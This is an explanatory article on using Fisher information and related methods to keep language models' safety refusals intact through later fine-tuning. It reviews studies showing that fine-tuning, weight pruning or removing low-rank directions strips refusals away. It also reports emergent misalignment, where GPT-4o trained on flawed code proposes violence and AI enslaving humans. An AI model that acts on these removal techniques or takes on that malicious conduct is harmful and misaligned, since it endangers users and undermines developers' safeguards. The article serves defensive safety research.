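# Using Fisher information to protect safety training during later fine-tuning

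## What are safety training, fine-tuning and Fisher information?

Fisher information measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to small changes in its parameters. A language model defines such a distribution, because its billions of parameters, called weights, determine how probable each possible answer to a prompt is. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals often weaken when someone later trains the model on something else. Fisher information shows which weight changes alter a model's answers most, so researchers have proposed using it to identify changes that later training should avoid.

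### What safety training changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the answer that already exists, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the answer and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y with n tokens is therefore a product:

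P(y | x, θ) = P(y₁ | x, θ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁, θ)

Here x is the prompt and θ is the set of all the weights. The logarithm of the product is a sum with one term per token. Training usually changes θ in small steps to increase this sum, the log-probability, for the desired answers.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers either show the model examples to imitate or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people prefer. A typical small set of examples is the 10,000 that *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) drew from a public dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals. The other half were harmless requests that sound harmful, which discourage a model from refusing any request that contains a suspicious word.

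Safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a model's answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with seven billion weights. The model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The version without safety training answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". This version could therefore already continue a refusal, but rarely started one. The token probabilities of the two versions also differed far more at the first few positions of an answer than at later ones.

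*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why nearly all the learning in safety training goes into the opening of an answer. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the model already gives high probability to the rest of it, and tokens the model already expects produce only a small training signal. The proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the later tokens. Real models are less certain, so the proof explains the tendency better than its exact size. Safety training can also change later tokens. The method in *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, which shifts probabilities throughout the reasoning and the final answer but barely changes answers to general prompts.

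### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as school mathematics problems or a company's code. The objective is still the sum of log-probabilities, now taken over the new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a new model as large as the original.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way that has since become common. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

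W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 98,000 when r = 4. The file that stores one fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and discard A and B.

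LoRA saves memory and storage, but it does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change. The product BA can alter every entry of W, though only in a restricted pattern. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore treat LoRA as no guarantee of preserving safety in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). In the mathematics below, Δ is the total change in the weights, whether from full fine-tuning or from BA.

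### Safety as the old task

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes the typical result of ordinary training on a second task as a model that is good at the second task but no longer good at the first. This happens because the new training objective contains no term for the old skill, so training fits the weights both tasks share to the new data alone. Continual learning, the field that studies how to train one model on a sequence of tasks, looks for ways to keep old skills without blocking new ones.

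Alssum and colleagues apply this picture to safety. They consider a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The company safety-trains a model, then fine-tunes it on data that a customer uploads. Safety is the old task, and the customer's task is the new one. Fine-tuning succeeds if the model learns what the customer wants and its error on safety examples stays about as low as before. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use a longer sequence, fine-tuning a model on code, then on German summaries, then on science questions.

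The analogy fits benign fine-tuning, where the data contain nothing harmful and the refusals fade as a side effect. It fits poisoned data less well. As Alssum and colleagues acknowledge, if a tenth of the customer's examples show the model complying with harmful requests, those examples directly contradict the old task. A method meant to prevent forgetting must then also keep the model from learning from those examples.

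### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

Protecting old behaviour requires a measure of how much it has changed. The distance between the old and new weights is a poor one, since a large move of some weights may leave every answer as it was and a small move of others may not. It makes more sense to compare the answers' probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

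KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

with the sum running over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a model refuses some request 99% of the time before fine-tuning and 90% of the time after. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.99 log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.10), or about 0.071. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.144, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, although for very small changes the order stops mattering.

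The link between this measure and the weights runs through the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability:

s(y) = ∇ log P(y | x, θ)

It has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability of answer y rises as that weight increases. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of the score multiplied by its own transpose:

F = average over prompts x of { average over answers y of [ s(y) s(y)ᵀ ] }

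Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the answers in the inner average are drawn from the model's own distribution, so likely answers count for more. Taking them from a dataset instead produces a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn against treating the two as interchangeable in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. Each diagonal entry of F is the mean squared score of one weight, and each off-diagonal entry is the mean product of the scores of two weights.

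A short derivation shows why F is useful. Fix one prompt and change the weights from θ to θ + Δ. The divergence of the new output distribution from the old is the average, over the old model's answers, of log P(y | θ) − log P(y | θ + Δ). For small Δ, a Taylor expansion gives

log P(y | θ + Δ) ≈ log P(y | θ) + s(y)ᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH(y)Δ

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. Two averages remain.

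- **The first-order term vanishes.** The score equals ∇P/P. Averaging it means multiplying by P and summing, which leaves Σ∇P, the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.
- **The second-order term gives F.** Differentiating the score once more yields H = ∇²P/P − s sᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, so the average of H is −F.

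What is left, after averaging over prompts as well, is

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) reaches the same result by differentiating the KL divergence twice. The formula omits terms of third order and higher in Δ, so it is reliable only close to the starting weights.

Doubling a small change in the weights therefore quadruples the change in the output distribution. The direction of the change matters even more than its size. In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) measure the length of a step by √(ΔᵀFΔ) instead of ordinary distance. A step that is short by this measure barely changes the model's outputs, even if it moves the weights a considerable distance.

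All of this holds only for the prompts that went into the average. An F computed on mathematics problems measures how much a change of weights affects mathematical answers, so it would assign no penalty to a change that removed refusals but left those answers intact. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and assumes that the model's answers already follow the ideal distribution before fine-tuning. The loss of safety then equals the KL divergence averaged over safety prompts, whatever data the fine-tuning used. The assumption is generous to the safety training, but the result identifies the relevant F as the one computed on harmful requests and any other prompts the developer wants the model to keep handling as before.

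### A model with one refusal logit

Since safety-trained models open so regularly with a stock refusal, a crude but useful simplification reduces the whole answer to one choice. The model refuses with probability p and complies with probability 1 − p, and a single logit z sets p:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the model refuses, the score with respect to z is 1 − p. If it complies, the score is −p. The average score is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, as it should be. The average squared score is

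F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

F reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Lowering z by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125 at p = 0.5 and about 0.00005 at p = 0.99. Both estimates are within 4% of the exact divergence.

So the more reliable a refusal becomes, the less Fisher information it carries. That looks backwards for a measure of what to protect, but it follows directly from the definition. When z is around 4.6, as it is at p = 0.99, a small push leaves the model refusing almost as often as before. F registers how sensitive the present behaviour is to a small change, and how much anyone values the behaviour does not enter into it. *Fisher Width* (2026) describes the same decline towards zero in logistic regression, the standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. It is also the arithmetic behind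 the weak training signal that Lyu and colleagues found at late tokens, because the slope of p as z changes is again p(1 − p). (Statistics textbooks often give the Fisher information of a yes-or-no outcome as 1/[p(1 − p)], which grows with confidence. That version treats p itself as the parameter. A network's weights act on p through the logit, so the version that shrinks is the relevant one.)

The step from the logit to the weights takes one application of the chain rule. For any yes-or-no outcome that depends on the weights only through z, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives

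F = p(1 − p) ∇z ∇zᵀ

where ∇z is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. For a single prompt this matrix penalises movement along one direction, ∇z, and leaves every other direction free. Suppose z is simply the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves z where it was, and the full matrix correctly charges nothing for it. The two diagonal entries alone would charge for both moves. Each further prompt can add a direction of its own, which is how a varied set of safety prompts comes to protect more of the model's behaviour than a narrow one.

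### The proposal and its tests

The proposal is to measure F for the safety-trained model on safety prompts, then constrain later training to avoid the weight changes that, according to F, would most alter the model's outputs on those prompts. Elastic weight consolidation does this by penalizing changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's diagonal entry in F. Garg and colleagues instead remove the part of each training step that would interfere with earlier tasks, a method they tested on small image-recognition problems. The penalty is attractive to a company that fine-tunes models because it requires only the old weights and the stored Fisher values during later training, not safety examples. For a model with seven billion weights, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so any practical version has to use an estimate.

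Researchers judge the outcome by two main numbers. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer:

attack success rate = 100 × (unsafe answers) / (harmful requests)

A second language model usually judges the answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use 240 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and a judge model trained for that set, so each answer changes the result by 0.4 percentage points. Alssum and colleagues average over three other test sets and use a different judge, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. The term "attack" can also be misleading. Qi and colleagues reserve it for cases where someone manipulates the model and use "harmfulness rate" for plain requests, but in the other two groups' fine-tuning experiments, the "attack" is often just a direct harmful question.

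Utility is the model's performance on the task it is being fine-tuned for. Alssum and colleagues measure it as the share of 500 mathematics problems the model solves at the first attempt, its accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, or the share of programming exercises it solves. Utility and attack success rate should be considered together, because a method that froze every weight would leave the attack success rate unchanged but teach the model nothing.

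Attack success rate and utility can both look good even when a model refuses too many harmless requests. A model that refused every request that sounded dangerous would have an attack success rate of zero, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that scores on the fine-tuning tasks stayed much the same even where over-refusal rose sharply. Careful studies therefore also measure the over-refusal rate, the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refuses.

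## How easily does later fine-tuning erase safety training?

Harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, and under harsh training settings a hundred examples are enough to remove most of them. In published results, some models kept almost all their refusals, while others went from refusing every harmful test request to answering more than 80% of them. Much of the difference comes from the data, the training settings and how researchers counted refusals.

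### The first measurements

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets that developers commonly use to teach models to follow instructions. They trained both models on Alpaca, which has about 50,000 instructions with answers, and Dolly, which has about 15,000. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. Each run lasted one epoch (a single pass through the data), and the Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings.

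The test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. This is a strict measure, because an answer that contained prohibited content but only partly did what the user wanted would get a 4 and not be counted.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
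|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on openly harmful data weakened safety far more than fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten harmful examples, repeated for five epochs, raised the rate of harmful responses to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

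Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may be suffering from catastrophic forgetting, or training on a dataset in which the assistant always does as it is told may pull it towards helpfulness and away from refusal. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell from 8.00 to 6.68 out of 10. This wider loss of ability fits forgetting, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

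### A hundred examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much greater damage from much less data. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its attack success rate on the 2023 paper's test set from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same training raised the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.3% to 63.6%. With 100 Dolly examples, the rate reached 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen.

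Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. After 256 additional safety examples, Llama refused every harmful test request, but fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 85.7%. With about 10,000 additional safety examples, the rate reached 59.6%. The damage also did not depend on a few harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety, which some earlier researchers had blamed. Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict, and the attack success rate still exceeded 52% in every case.

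These figures are at the upper end of what a careful developer should expect. The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, was 2.5 times the one Meta recommended for Llama 2, and the model went through the examples five times. Training took only 25 steps, against roughly 390 in the 2023 Alpaca run, but the steps were large and computed from small batches of 20 examples. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%. After the same training with 5,000 examples, it was 28.0%, so close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options that nobody would deploy the model.

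The LoRA runs are more worrying in practice. With 100 examples, LoRA left Llama's attack success rate at 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the rate reached 44.8% but MMLU fell by only about three points, so a developer who checked only the model's general knowledge would have seen little wrong. Qwen's attack success rate was only 9.1% under the same conditions.

"Erase" may also be too strong a word. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Even without further training, forcing the answer to begin with an apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the fine-tuned model must have kept much of that information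 and stopped using it. This agrees with the evidence that safety training works largely through an answer's first few tokens.

### Guard models

Some developers place a guard model, a language model trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, in front of their main model. They may fine-tune the guard to handle text in fields such as medicine or law better. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples with a memory-saving form of LoRA. Granite Guardian, a two-billion-weight guard from IBM, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard's rose from 5% to 15%.

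Those percentages come from 20 prompts, so each prompt counts for five percentage points. Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to none. The 95% confidence intervals are about 62–97% before and 0–17% after, so refusals clearly collapsed on prompts of this kind. Llama Guard went from one refusal to three, which could easily be chance. WildGuard's fall from seven to one is probably real, but 20 prompts are too few to estimate its size precisely. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs.

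A second weakness is that Hossain and colleagues used keywords to classify each answer as refusal, compliance or neither. After fine-tuning, all 20 of Granite Guardian's answers were off-topic and incoherent, and were classified as "neither". Its internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts had become almost identical, so it had stopped working as a guard. But it had not begun to help with harmful requests, and an attack success rate computed from the same answers would have been zero both before and after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's answers were classified as "neither", probably because it normally replies with a label such as "unsafe" and the keywords were refusal phrases.

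In a larger test on four public sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. This is a clear deterioration, but much milder than a fall in refusals from 35% to 5% would suggest. Hossain and colleagues argue that guards are more fragile than general-purpose models, and compare Granite Guardian's 85-point drop with a drop of about 55 points that they attribute to the 2023 paper. However, the largest change in that paper's main results for harmless data was 26.3 points, and this was a change in harmful answers, not refusals, so the comparison only weakly supports their claim.

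### How much better settings help

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested whether gentler training, such as smaller steps and larger batches, would reduce the damage to safety training. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the number of batches that contribute to each step while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. They then tried 520 plainly worded harmful requests from the AdvBench set. The attack success rate was 16.0% with their default settings and 4.6% with the best combination. The model's conversation score also rose, from 4.46 to 4.89.

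They then added weight averaging. Alongside the weights θₜ that training produces at step t, the software keeps a running average:

average at step t = η × (average at step t − 1) + (1 − η) × θₜ

The averaging is meant to keep the final model closer to the original. It lowered the attack success rate to 2.7% in the main comparison and 2.5% in a second one. But the printed formula can hardly explain so large an effect. At the best reported value, η = 0.25, the original weights make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps, so the result should be nearly the same as the latest weights. The results are better evidence that some gentle procedure worked than that this formula describes it.

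Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on two models with about three billion weights and added WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past refusals.

| Model, fine-tuned on Dolly | Test requests | Default settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
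| Qwen2.5-3B | AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3 | AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 | WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

Good settings removed most of the damage on plain requests, but attack success rates on disguised requests were still between 37% and 71%. It is unclear how much of this is due to fine-tuning, because the comparison does not include the models before fine-tuning, and disguised requests often succeed even against models that have not been fine-tuned.

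Tuning the settings also lowered Llama's score on harmless requests that resemble the disguised harmful ones, from 80.5% with the defaults to 74.8%, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be over-refusal. Weight averaging kept the score at 80.0%.

Careless settings cannot fully explain the earlier results. The 2023 Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings, including a batch size of 128, and the harmfulness rate still rose by 11 to 19 points. Kim and colleagues used a default batch size of 8. The two groups also measured harm differently. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "Sorry", "illegal" and even "Hello!", so a harmful answer with a polite opening would count as safe.

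The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. Training Llama on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a dataset of instructions with worked explanations, gave an attack success rate of 0.0%. With 50,000 examples, the rate was 0.19%. Training on Alpaca, which is about the same size as the larger ORCA sample, gave 18.5%. ORCA's measured similarity to safety data was too slight to explain the difference. Harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals, but nobody can yet tell from a dataset's subject matter whether it will.

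### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour while leaving its refusals mostly in place. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended violence, and others proposed that AI should enslave humans. Across eight questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

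This is called emergent misalignment. The eight questions make it look more frequent than it is, because the researchers selected them for showing interesting behaviour. On a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with others that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The second group complied but did not turn malicious in ordinary conversation. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests. Training on secure code did not produce the malicious behavior, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The model seems to learn something about what sort of assistant would slip flaws into a user's code, and then to behave like that assistant elsewhere.

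Forgetting may still play a part. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, suggest that narrow training may partly undo safety training and let patterns from the model's initial training on general text return. They also saw some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, although the most downvoted answers caused more. But Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a model that had never had safety training, which is evidence against forgetting as the full explanation.

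An attack success rate or a Fisher matrix computed only on harmful requests would mostly miss emergent misalignment.

### Stopping early

Researchers disagree about whether better training choices can prevent emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, repeating the training with a different random seed for most of the open models. Both versions then completed 240 sentences, including one that begins with a betrayal of trust. Another language model scored the completions, and the researchers measured the difference between the two versions' scores.

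GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs, and three more did in one. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last copy saved during training that did not differ significantly from its secure-code counterpart. In five runs, that copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 87% and 75%. OpenAI's service does not give access to intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

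Early stopping worked much less well on medical data. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of task performance. This makes sense if the harmful behaviour is most of what the models learn from the data. A model can learn to write flawed code before it becomes hostile in general, but it can hardly learn to give dangerous medical advice without putting the people it advises at risk.

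Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic about early stopping for code too. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, they saw coding skill develop before misalignment became visible at step 40. But the skill kept improving afterwards, and they concluded that early stopping was not a simple remedy. Both groups found that the model learned most of the task before it became visibly misaligned. They disagree largely about how much of the remaining improvement a developer should give up.

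Changing the learning rate schedule without stopping training sooner did not help in the one case Zhang and colleagues examined. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. No schedule made the model meaningfully safer without making it learn the data less well. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the harmful advice, the more misaligned it became.

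None of this shows that early stopping preserves refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the secure-code model's score from the insecure-code model's, which removes any damage that both kinds of training cause. That would include the loss of refusals from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of the detailed measurements of lost refusals come from models with between one and eight billion weights. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to much larger models. Emergent misalignment tended to be more severe in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between the number of weights and the severity of the effect after training on code, and 0.90 after training on medical advice. There is less evidence about refusals in large models. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its refusals than Llama-2-7B in the 2023 experiments, but OpenAI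 controlled most of its training settings, so the difference may have little to do with size. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) showed that data with no harmful content can also weaken refusals in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though in a deliberate attack rather than ordinary use.

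## Does safety depend on a small set of weights that could be protected?

A few per cent of a model's weights matter far more to its refusals than the rest, but freezing those weights during fine-tuning has not reliably preserved the refusals. Protecting selected weights can work only if safety is concentrated in them and training cannot remove it by changing other weights. There is fairly good evidence that safety is concentrated, but much weaker evidence that training cannot remove it through other weights, and the most direct experiment found that it can.

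### Separating safety weights from general-skill weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that Llama-2-7B-Chat needs for refusing harmful requests but not for much else. They gave every weight w one importance score for safety and another for general skill:

importance of w = average over examples of | w × ∂L/∂w |

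Here L is the negative log-probability of the example's answer, and the product estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero. The safety examples were harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals. The general-skill examples came from Alpaca, with safety-related examples removed.

This score is closely related to Fisher information. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ implies that setting a single weight wᵢ to zero changes the output distribution by about ½wᵢ²Fᵢᵢ, where Fᵢᵢ is that weight's diagonal Fisher entry. The quantity wᵢ²Fᵢᵢ is an average of (wᵢ × ∂L/∂wᵢ)², while Wei and colleagues average |wᵢ × ∂L/∂wᵢ|.

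A weight with a high safety score may also be essential for writing grammatical sentences. To separate the two roles, the researchers took the weights with the highest safety scores and discarded any that also ranked near the top for general skill. With a cut-off of 5% for both scores, 2.4% of the weights remained.

### What happened when the researchers removed them

Setting those 2.4% of weights to zero raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 92%. Average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores instead, without sparing those important for general skill, lowered accuracy to about 0.35.

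The loss of general skill was larger than Wei and colleagues suggest when they call it mild. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. The fall to 0.51 therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The reported attack success rate may also be too high, because any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, even an incoherent one.

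A second version of the experiment is more convincing. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the researchers identified the directions in its output that were most active when the model refused. They removed only the part of those directions that did not overlap with the ones most important for general skill. Removing six of the 4,096 directions in each matrix raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at about 0.58. When they removed individual weights instead, the best setting that kept accuracy at 0.58 removed 0.86% of the weights and gave an attack success rate of only 6% on plain requests.

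The random control belongs to a different experiment, in which the researchers removed the weights with the *lowest* safety scores. Removing 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and noticeably weakened safety. Removing the lowest-scoring weights kept accuracy above 0.5 and slightly improved the model's resistance to an attack that samples several answers to each request. The scores therefore contain information about which weights matter, but the 3% removal had no random control, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage removing any 3% of the weights would have caused.

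### Different safety data select different weights

If safety depended on a fixed set of weights, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with ten datasets and four published methods. They divided the number of weights selected with all ten datasets by the number selected with at least one, so a result of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

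On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the importance score described above gave a result between 0.29 and 0.42, depending on the cut-off. The result fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 after the researchers discarded the weights that also mattered for general skill. For a method that selects whole rows or columns of a matrix, called neurons, the result fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. But ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would have almost none in common, so even an overlap of 0.17 is far above chance. The results suggest that the selections share a core set of weights, while the rest vary with the data. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also found a small set of safety neurons that was consistent across trials, but it overlapped heavily with the neurons responsible for helpful answers.

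The choice of harmful requests still affects which weights a developer would protect. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs, datasets with more similar requests tended to yield more similar sets of important weights. A developer who uses only one kind of harmful request to find these weights may leave the safety training for other kinds less well protected.

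### What happened when the researchers froze them

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The frozen set was broader than the set they had removed earlier because it included weights that were also important for general skill. The table gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
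|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped with 10 examples, but only when it covered a large share of the model. With 100 examples, freezing almost half the weights made no difference, and freezing two-thirds lowered the rate by only five points.

This does not contradict the removal experiment. Removing a part shows that the model, as it stands, needs that part to refuse. Freezing the part protects the refusals only if changes to other weights cannot undo them even though the part itself stays the same, which is a much stronger condition.

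The refusal logit z from the first section gives a numerical example of this. Suppose z = w₁ + w₂, with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −0.4. Then z = 4.6 and the model refuses 99% of the time. Setting w₁ to zero gives z = −0.4 and lowers the refusal rate to 40%, so w₁ is necessary. But if w₁ is frozen, training can still lower the refusal rate to 40% by changing w₂ to −5.4.

The importance score would also be a poor guide to what to freeze here. A small change in either weight moves z by the same amount, so the two gradients are equal. But the score multiplies each gradient by the size of the weight, which makes w₁ look 12.5 times as important as w₂. Multiplying by size is sensible for predicting the effect of removing a weight, but not for this purpose. The diagonal Fisher values of the two weights are equal, so a Fisher-based penalty would at least resist changes to both.

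Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Their experiment fits that explanation but does not test it. Training may instead have changed the many unfrozen weights that already influenced refusals, as w₂ does in the example.

### Using the aligned model's weights as a guide

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, try to protect a direction of movement instead of a set of weights. Many developers release both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an aligned version with safety training. AsFT subtracts the base weights from the aligned weights and treats the difference, d, as a safe direction. It splits each fine-tuning update ΔW into a part along d and a part perpendicular to it, and penalises the perpendicular part:

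loss = task loss + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖²

C is the projection onto d, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no safety examples.

AsFT's reported results are strong for poisoned data. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. Averaged over four tasks, AsFT cut the attack success rate from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised task performance from 63.1% to 65.6%. On school mathematics alone, the attack success rate fell from 56.0% to 14.4% and accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%. Benign data left much less room for improvement. After training on harmless news classification, the attack success rate was 2.4% without AsFT and 1.6% with it.

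It is less clear that d relates specifically to safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that the difference between an aligned model and its base version also includes training to follow instructions and match human preferences. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined the main directions of this difference in five models. Keeping only the part of an update along those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of the same size, whether the update came from training on mathematics or on harmful answers. When the researchers removed those directions from an update trained on mixed data, harmfulness fell about as fast as with random directions, but mathematical skill fell faster.

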